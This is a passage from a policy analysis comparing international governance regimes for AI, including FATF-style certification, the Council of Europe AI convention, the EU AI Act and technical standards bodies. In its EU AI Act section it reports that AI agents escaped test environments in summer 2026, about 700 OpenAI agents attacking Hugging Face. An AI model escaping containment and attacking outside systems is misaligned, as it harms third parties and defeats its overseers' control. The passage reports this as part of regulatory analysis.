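After Indonesia joined in 2023, FATF had 38 member countries and territories, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Twenty-seven of the 38 belonged to the OECD. The others were Argentina, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia (whose membership FATF had suspended), Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Africa. Non-OECD members can also hold office. In June 2026 the plenary approved an Indian official as FATF's next vice-president, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Most other countries take part only through their regional bodies, whose delegates can speak in the plenary but have no part in its decisions.

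FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June 2026. After the October removals, 18 remained, including Angola, Bolivia, Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam. None of these 18 or the three on the black list is a member of FATF or the OECD in its own right.

FATF membership does not protect a country from being grey-listed. Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa were all members when FATF grey-listed them, though it has never listed a G7 country. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not grey-list the country. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and will publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

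Bias is only part of the explanation, because a state with few trained investigators will do badly even if the assessors are fair. At the October meeting, FATF's president said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had been rated low for effectiveness. Still, a seat in the plenary helps a state protect itself or a friendly state, and Kenya has no comparable way to do so. FATF decides by consensus, and in February 2018, according to press accounts, China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye at first resisted an American push to grey-list Pakistan. The decision went through after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections, and Pakistan stayed on the list until October 2022.

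### The tax deal: more seats, but a late start

The OECD tried a more inclusive approach to corporate tax. In 2015 OECD and G20 countries completed a package of measures against tax avoidance by multinationals. A year later they opened the Inclusive Framework, in which any jurisdiction could take part "on an equal footing" if it paid an annual fee and accepted four minimum standards from the package. More than 140 eventually joined. The framework decides by consensus, which formally gives every member a strong say. But the newcomers joined after others had chosen the main problems and written the first rules, and many could not send enough specialists to follow the technical meetings.

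In October 2021, 136 of the 140 members agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals and a plan to let countries tax more of the profits that the very largest companies earn from local customers. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused. The African Tax Administration Forum had wanted a minimum of at least 20%. African officials also objected that the plan would give their countries too little profit to tax and would require governments to give up their own taxes on digital services.

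African states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote. In November 2023 one of its committees voted 125 to 48, with most OECD members against, to start work on a UN framework convention on tax. Negotiators are due to finish the convention and two protocols in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The majority could start negotiations despite rich countries' objections, but it cannot make those countries ratify the convention or its protocols.

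President Trump had already declared in January 2025 that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered retaliatory taxes on investors from countries that applied the minimum tax to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from the tax's main cross-border rules, and in January 2026 the Inclusive Framework, by then with 147 members, accepted the exemption. Dozens of countries still have minimum-tax laws and can top up the tax on profits that American companies earn within their borders, so a former OECD chief of staff overstates the effect in IPS Journal by saying that the American withdrawal made the effort unravel. But the episode shows that a seat does not guarantee influence. The deal went ahead in 2021 even though four developing countries refused it, whereas the later American refusal changed the terms for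 everyone.

### Certifying countries for AI

Several researchers have proposed using the financial model for AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Like FATF, it would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum standards and was able to enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make it easier for developers to protect their secrets. Governments could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

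In the example scheme, a certified country would have to license models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP (a tenth of the EU's threshold), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The scheme therefore combines safety standards with compute standards.

Participating countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Similarly, the US aviation regulator can already bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards.

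The proposal includes an optional rule that a country must adopt these trade restrictions itself to be certified. International sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that kept trading freely with uncertified countries could lose its certification, so countries would enforce the restrictions by default. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that if one key market left, others might follow. They also recognise that software is harder to stop at a border than goods.

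Participating countries would act through their own laws, so the scheme would not need a treaty to give the new organisation special powers. A small group of countries could start it and admit others later, as FATF did. Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers on the governing board from the start, which would give them more say than FATF gave the countries it later listed.

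President Macron has since taken up part of the idea. In a video message to a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call, dpa-AFX reported. By his count, 18 heads of state and government had signed it. As reported, he did not specify which markets he meant or who would decide. France could not impose such a condition alone, because the EU controls its members' trade policy and already has powers to restrict models under its own law.

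The effect would also depend on whether the condition applied to companies or to countries. A condition on companies would let through signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic and put pressure on Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. If it applied to countries, it would shut out nearly every leading model, even those from signatory companies, because the US government did not sign. Either version would need measurable requirements. FATF's assessors work from a detailed method with 11 defined outcomes, while the Paris Call's promises are loose enough that most developers could claim to keep them.

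### Why the leading AI states are hard to list

The United States helps to enforce FATF's lists, and banks take them seriously largely because they need access to dollars and fear American regulators. The lists also work because a listed country usually needs foreign banks more than those banks need its business. In AI, the companies that a safety standard would have to restrain are based in the United States and China. A club without these two countries could refuse to certify either, but its members would then have to give up the models, cloud services and chips that their own firms depend on.

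The leading state can also withhold the product first, so states that need access to it cannot easily threaten the supplier with exclusion. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). At the G7 summit the following week, Macron asked Washington for access. Deccan Herald's *India, France stress need to collaborate and develop AI* (2026) reported that Indian officials saw a similar problem for India, since countries that lag in AI risk depending on decisions taken by others.

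AI also has no close equivalent to the banks, thousands of private firms that check foreign customers because their own regulators may punish them if they don't. Cloud providers could do some of this checking, but the largest are American, and some build frontier models themselves.

Market access still gives other countries some leverage. American developers want to sell in Europe and India, and a large enough group of buyers could probably win concessions on testing or incident reports, which cost a company much less than losing the market. Certification could also work well on countries that host large data centres but depend on imported chips. Without American or Chinese support, though, it would mostly constrain those countries rather than the main developers. Nuclear inspections were easier to agree on because the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting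 the bomb. Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests in AI are as well aligned.

### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Legally, no state. In practice FATF's standards constrain almost every country that needs foreign banks, and domestic laws bind the banks themselves.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** No. Certification for AI is still a proposal, and so is Macron's condition.
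3. **What happens on a breach?** FATF lists the country publicly, and it can lose foreign capital for years. No G7 country has ever faced this.
4. **How long did it take?** FATF wrote its recommendations in under a year but published its first list of failing countries only in 2000, 11 years after its founding. The minimum tax took about five years from the first proposals in 2019 to the first national laws in force.
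5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** China, India and a few others share in FATF's decisions and can sometimes help to block one. Chad is heard through a regional body. In the Inclusive Framework more than 100 non-OECD jurisdictions have a formal part in the consensus, though few have been able to use it to change a deal.

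## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first treaty devoted to AI. Unlike FATF's recommendations, which most governments follow even though they have no legal force, it contains legal duties. But the convention was not yet in force in November 2026, so nobody had to carry out those duties.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU members belong to it. Its AI treaty is formally called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A framework convention sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later agreements.

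### Seven years and one ratification

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a temporary committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. That committee finished a paper on what the treaty might contain in December 2021, and in 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to draft and negotiate it. The Committee of Ministers, where each member government has a seat, adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Signing began on 5 September 2024 at a meeting of justice ministers in Vilnius. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists ten signatories from that day, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Georgia and Moldova.

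Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the duties would apply from 1 May.

So far only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to a separate Council of Europe (2026) notice. In October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed one ratification in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Some websites wrongly report more. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*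 (Werner, 2024) said that the treaty had passed the ratification threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025, and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed in its own name.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its member states are unlikely to supply the missing ratifications. The European Commission based its plan for joining on the EU's exclusive competence in the field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published proposal for the conclusion of the AI convention* (2025), and none of the 27 has signed separately. In practice, the three have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed,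 but they include several very small states and Ukraine, which is at war.

Ratification is slow even for a willing signatory. The EU already had its AI Act when it signed, yet it took another 20 months to ratify. The Commission made its proposal in June 2025, and the European Parliament agreed in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member governments gave final approval in April. The British government cannot ratify until it has laid the treaty before Parliament. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, still has to analyse how the treaty fits its national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

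Governments may also have self-interested reasons for the delay. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work is summarised in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the convention "expressive hard law". On his account, governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, and ratifying mostly adds obligations. Some may also worry that the treaty's follow-up body would gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while their competitors stayed outside. Jimoh's account fits the record of 21 signatures and one ratification, but so does ordinary parliamentary delay, and two years is not unusually long for a treaty.

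### What parties would have to do

The treaty applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a city used such a system to decide who receives a welfare benefit, the state would have to ensure that someone documents how the system works and is used, that rejected applicants can get enough of this information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority. Where appropriate, people should also be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

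These remedies rest on seven general principles, including equality, privacy, accountability and reliability. Parties must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and they must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party must have at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job.

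A government may be able to do most of this with laws it already has. The treaty repeatedly uses the phrase "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that keeping existing ones can be enough. Guidance and circulars also count as measures. The report also makes clear that the treaty applies to AI the human rights a party has already accepted and creates no new ones.

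*The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, from the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, describes the treaty's language as mostly that of "encouragement and promotion rather than precisely drawn legal rights". That description fits the articles on reliability and digital literacy. The duty to have an independent overseer is firmer, because an opposition party or a newspaper can check whether one exists and has a budget. Some governments like the loose wording. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, told Meta.mk that he particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to each country's legal system.

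### The choice over private companies

Article 3 requires parties to apply the treaty to their own public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other private companies, including a frontier developer selling to the public, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

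By October 2026, three signatories had declared how they will deal with companies under the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them. The EU will too, and intends to use the AI Act to do so for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify any. The remaining 18 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, do not have to make a declaration until they ratify.

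The second option could be much weaker than the first. The Council of Europe's explanatory report allows parties to meet it through voluntary measures, without new legislation. A government could therefore argue that a code of conduct like the G7's fulfils its binding obligation. The drafters expected parties that chose this option to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline.

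The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that the treaty should cover private actors, and it regretted that the final draft did not cover them "to an equal extent", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* noted. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the arrangement a "get-out clause". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, goes further and describes most private-sector activity as exempt. Every party must still do something about companies and report what it has done, so the activity is not strictly exempt, but a company in a country that chooses voluntary measures may notice little difference.

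### National security and frontier models

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. The security exemption depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out. It can apply when an intelligence agency or its contractor uses a language model to sort intercepted messages, but not when a hospital uses the same model. The convention also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

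Security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention gives no outside body the power to review a government's claim that national security is involved. Frontier models make this gap bigger than it would have been a decade ago, because governments increasingly treat the most capable models as strategic assets, and the same system may serve a ministry of defence and millions of private customers.

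The convention does not mention frontier or general-purpose models, and it has no compute threshold. A model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP and a small program that ranks job applications fall under the same articles if both could affect people's rights. This is sensible for a human rights treaty, since the risk-scoring system that helped Dutch tax officials wrongly accuse thousands of parents of benefit fraud needed very little computing power. But under the convention, no duty applies to a model merely because it is unusually capable.

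The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) asks parties to require testing "where appropriate" before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each government decides what is appropriate. The convention names no particular tests, such as whether a system can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it doesn't require developers to show the results to anyone abroad.

Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with rights. The treaty does not define when a model becomes available, so a company that uses a new model only internally could argue that it is still doing research. The voluntary Paris Call avoids this gap. According to the explanatory report, once a model is released, its design and development should also comply with the treaty, which gives a regulator some reason to examine how the company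 built it.

The research exemption does not cover the information-sharing provision in Article 25, which requires parties to exchange, as appropriate, useful information about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that have emerged in research. Governments could use this provision to warn one another about a dangerous model before its release. But they would first have to learn about the danger, and the convention does not oblige developers to tell them.

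### A follow-up body without penalties

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each party must send the Conference a report within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference can discuss problems, propose amendments, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the text. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these recommendations are not legally binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith.

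The Conference has no inspectors, no power to fine and no equivalent of FATF's grey list. If two parties disagree, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method they both choose, and the Conference can give them only a non-binding opinion. It can restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the organisation's basic values. A similar rule covers non-members, but neither rule is a penalty for breaking the AI treaty.

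Governments deliberately gave the Conference few powers, but they have not yet settled how it will use them. It will write its own rules of procedure, by consensus, within a year of the treaty's entry into force. It will also decide the format of the national reports, a choice that will fall to the states that ratify first. Detailed questions with published answers would make it easier for journalists and rival governments to spot a party that had done nothing, while vague questions would produce the kind of self-description that the OECD already collects from companies.

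National authorities and courts will have to do most of the enforcement. People in Council of Europe states can also take a human rights complaint involving AI to the European Court of Human Rights under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, which already applies. The court's judgments bind the state concerned. The AI treaty gives the court no new jurisdiction, and people in Canada or Uruguay cannot take complaints there.

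### Who wrote the text and who can join

The Council of Europe's 46 members drafted the convention with the EU and 11 non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The 11 took part as observers, and only the 46 members could vote when the Committee of Ministers adopted the text. Of the 57 states, 23 were outside the OECD: 19 from Europe or the Caucasus, plus Argentina, the Holy See, Peru and Uruguay. No African state took part, and neither did China, India or Brazil.

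| States in the drafting | Number | Signed themselves | Covered by the EU's ratification | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members in the OECD | 27 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members outside the OECD | 19 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Other OECD states | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Other non-OECD states | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 57 | 20 | 27 | 10 |

Twelve of the 20 signatory states are outside the OECD, most of them small European countries such as Albania, Andorra and Moldova. Uruguay, which signed in September 2025, is the only one of the twelve outside Europe. Argentina and Peru helped draft the treaty but have not signed it.

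Formal status did not determine a state's influence in the talks. Press accounts at the time described the United States, an observer without a vote, as the leading advocate of letting each party decide how to treat companies, which the European Commission opposed. The final Article 3 gives parties that choice. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The Europeans wanted American participation, which gave Washington leverage. Uruguay was also an observer, but it had no frontier developers to bring into the treaty.

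States that did not help draft the treaty cannot join until it is in force, which for now excludes 133 of the 155 UN members outside the OECD. Once it is in force, a state such as Kenya would need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers. The Committee would first have to consult the existing parties and obtain the consent of every one, so any party could block the invitation. It would then have to approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority that includes all the parties with a seat on the Committee.

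A late joiner accepts the text almost as it stands. The only reservation available is for federal states whose central government cannot legislate on everything. A new party can still choose how to cover companies, and it has the same standing as the others in the Conference. It can propose amendments, but these need the approval of the Committee of Ministers, where a non-European party has no seat, and then take effect only if all parties accept them. After ratifying, Uruguay could therefore block any amendment, and even another country's accession, but it could not pass its own amendment without the European governments' support.

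The unanimity rule also makes it hard to turn the convention into a frontier safety treaty. Every party would have to agree to an amendment adding a compute threshold, and again each time the threshold needed updating. A separate protocol is more likely. No single party could veto it, but governments that did not want the stricter rules could avoid them by not ratifying it.

### An open treaty or a European export?

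According to its preamble, the convention is meant to provide "a globally applicable legal framework", and the Council of Europe has some record of providing one. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime now has about 80 parties, including Ghana, Nigeria, Brazil and the Philippines. For a small country, joining an existing treaty takes far fewer resources than negotiating a new one, and the AI convention's flexible wording lets countries with little regulatory capacity start from the laws they have. Hoxtell also counts that flexibility among the treaty's strengths, along with the absence of rules tied to a particular technology.

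Others see the convention as a way to spread European law. When the EU signed it, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen posted that Europe's AI Act was "going global", according to Agence Europe. The Commission also begins its case for ratification, in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), by presenting the AI Act as a global standard. In *Regulating AI from Europe*, Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) analyse the convention and the AI Act together as European regulatory instruments that appeared in the same summer.

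Von der Leyen overstated how closely the treaty resembles the AI Act. The treaty has neither the Act's detailed product requirements nor its fines for companies. It takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and its most contested article reflects American wishes at least as much as European ones. A country could comply with the treaty without copying the AI Act.

The complaint is stronger about control of the institution. European governments approve amendments and send the invitations, and they opened the drafting only to states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". A country may agree with every principle in the text and still object to asking the Council for permission to join. India has stayed out of the Council's cybercrime convention partly because it did not help write it, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime treaty after a campaign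 led by Russia. The AI convention could easily end up in the same position, with a respectable number of parties from several continents but without China or India.

### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** No one yet. Once the treaty is in force it will bind the states that ratify it, and the EU, but companies only through domestic law.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** Only indirectly. Each party chooses how to cover private companies, and nothing in the treaty is specific to frontier models or compute.
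3. **What happens on a breach?** Other parties can ask questions and make recommendations. The Conference cannot punish a state for breaking the treaty.
4. **How long did it take?** Five years from the first committee to the opening for signature. After seven years, the duties still do not apply.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** Moldova and other European non-members of the OECD could draft and vote. Uruguay could help to draft, and could block amendments if it ratified. China and Chad had no part in the text and would need the consent of every party to join.

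## EU law and technical standards: rules that reach other countries through trade

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties directly on private developers, a choice the Council of Europe's convention leaves to each party. The EU can legislate for all 27 member states at once, and the Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in their common market, wherever the company is based. Technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover more countries, but they are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them.

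### A law for anyone who sells in Europe

The European Commission, which proposes and helps to enforce EU law, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while the Council of the EU and the European Parliament were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on such models before reaching a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the new chapter has applied since 2 August 2025.

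The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that these duties apply wherever the provider is established and whether or not it charges for the model. A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral in Paris, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

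The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computing went into it. Providers must document how they built the model, tell companies that build on it what it can do, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

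### The threshold for systemic risk

Systemic risks, in the Act's sense, come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety, rights or the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1, a model from July 2024, to do the calculation. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

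$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is almost four times the threshold. The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of peak, this comes to about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$. The two results differ by about 16%, and the guidelines permit an error of 30%. Because Llama 3.1 was already on the market in August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply.

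Developers must count the computing they use to fine-tune a model and to generate private training data, including data they later discard. They do not have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one (distillation). A developer could therefore produce a very capable small model and stay under the threshold, although the Commission can designate such a model individually.

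A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so falls outside the class, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe.

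Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to produce harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattacks. These duties apply to open-source developers too.

Changing the threshold is fairly easy. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or chips make it outdated. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and national parliaments don't have to ratify the change. Under the Council of Europe's convention, any party could block such an update.

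### The Code of Practice

The Act describes most duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a code with more specific measures. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

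A company that follows the safety chapter must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. After a serious incident, it must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

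In October 2026, the news site Arab48 named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must comply with the Act either way, and those that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. This legal duty is the main difference from the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, which contain many similar promises.

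### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 91 of the Act it can require documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with one.

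The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One asked about security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data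 nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies also received requests. All the companies asked about safety had replied by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from test environments during the summer. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. She said that both had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic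 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

In November, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could still open investigations, although some press reports, including *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), had already described its work as an investigation. At that point the Commission had not announced a fine, a sales restriction or a recall under these rules.

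Any penalty for the summer's attacks would also face a legal obstacle. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes one used for research or development before it goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The guidelines partly support the Commission, because they start a model's lifecycle at its main training run and treat cyberattacks as reportable incidents. But only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the guidelines acknowledge. If the lawyers are right, the EU has little power over a dangerous model that its developer has never offered for sale.

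Staffing is another constraint. In the spring, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission prefers to hold technical talks with providers first and keeps its formal powers for cases that talks do not resolve. That is a sensible way for a small office to learn about a new industry, but it depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

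### How ISO and IEC adopt a standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, some of them government agencies, like China's, and others private associations, like the American one. ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI.

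A new standard normally starts with a proposal from a national body. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and in a large committee at least five must promise to supply experts. Those experts write the draft, and the committee comments on it, sometimes over several rounds. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an almost finished version. If it needs technical changes after that, a final eight-week vote usually follows. The process often takes about three years.

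The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If 36 participating members vote and 27 approve, the draft meets the first condition with 75%. But if another 12 national bodies vote and 6 of them object, 15 of the 48 votes (31%) are against, and the draft fails. No single country has a veto, but a group of countries that did not help to write a standard can stop it if they organise in time.

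### How the ITU differs, and what it decided in Doha

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states, each with one vote. Companies and universities join its technical work, but governments control the organisation. Any member state at the deciding meeting can generally block a standard with policy or regulatory implications, so a small state has more formal power than in ISO. More routine technical standards go through a faster procedure, mostly by written comment.

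ITU standards are recommendations, except for the Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of radio frequencies (Business News This Week, *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges*, 2026). The ITU could therefore host binding rules if its members wanted them, but its AI standards mostly concern telecommunications networks, video and similar uses. Governments can still use ITU standards as ready-made policy. In 2019 Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, which countries without their own technical staff could adopt unchanged.

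The ITU's highest body met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, with 179 member states taking part. They agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards for information and communication technologies, and help developing countries build skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). These decisions set the ITU's own work programme, and none of the reported outcomes puts a duty on a frontier developer or sets a compute threshold.

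### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

EU law is particularly direct in giving standards legal force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a legal requirement, and they often adopt or adapt an ISO or IEC text. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the finished text becomes a "harmonised standard". A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

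The company may still comply in another way, but it must then prove that it complies without the help of that presumption, which is usually slower and more expensive. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose certain toy-safety standards, which their publishers had been selling.

For general-purpose models, the Commission regards the Code of Practice as a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist. Signing the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that comes with following those standards. A standards committee may therefore eventually decide much of what counts as adequate testing of a frontier model in Europe. Progress has been slow even for ordinary AI products. The Commission requested the first AI standards in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025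 deadline.

Other laws refer to standards more loosely. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, offered a legal defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework and corrected their violations. Private contracts can go further. If a bank requires its AI supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier without one loses the sale, and one that lets its certificate lapse may be in breach of contract. Anthropic and several large cloud companies hold such certificates. To issue one, an auditor checks how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

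### What the WTO requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) does not write AI standards, but Article 2.4 of its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use other bodies' relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, if those standards exist or are nearly complete. A member may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal, such as protecting health.

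Peru, a developing country with a much smaller market, used this article successfully against the EU. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while a voluntary international food standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifying word, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru cited the standard in a complaint in 2001 and won the following year, and the EU changed its rule.

In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body found that an agreement which new states could join only by invitation was not open enough to count as an international standardising body. By that reasoning, a G7 code or an OECD recommendation would probably not qualify as an international standard under Article 2.4, while ISO, IEC and ITU standards could.

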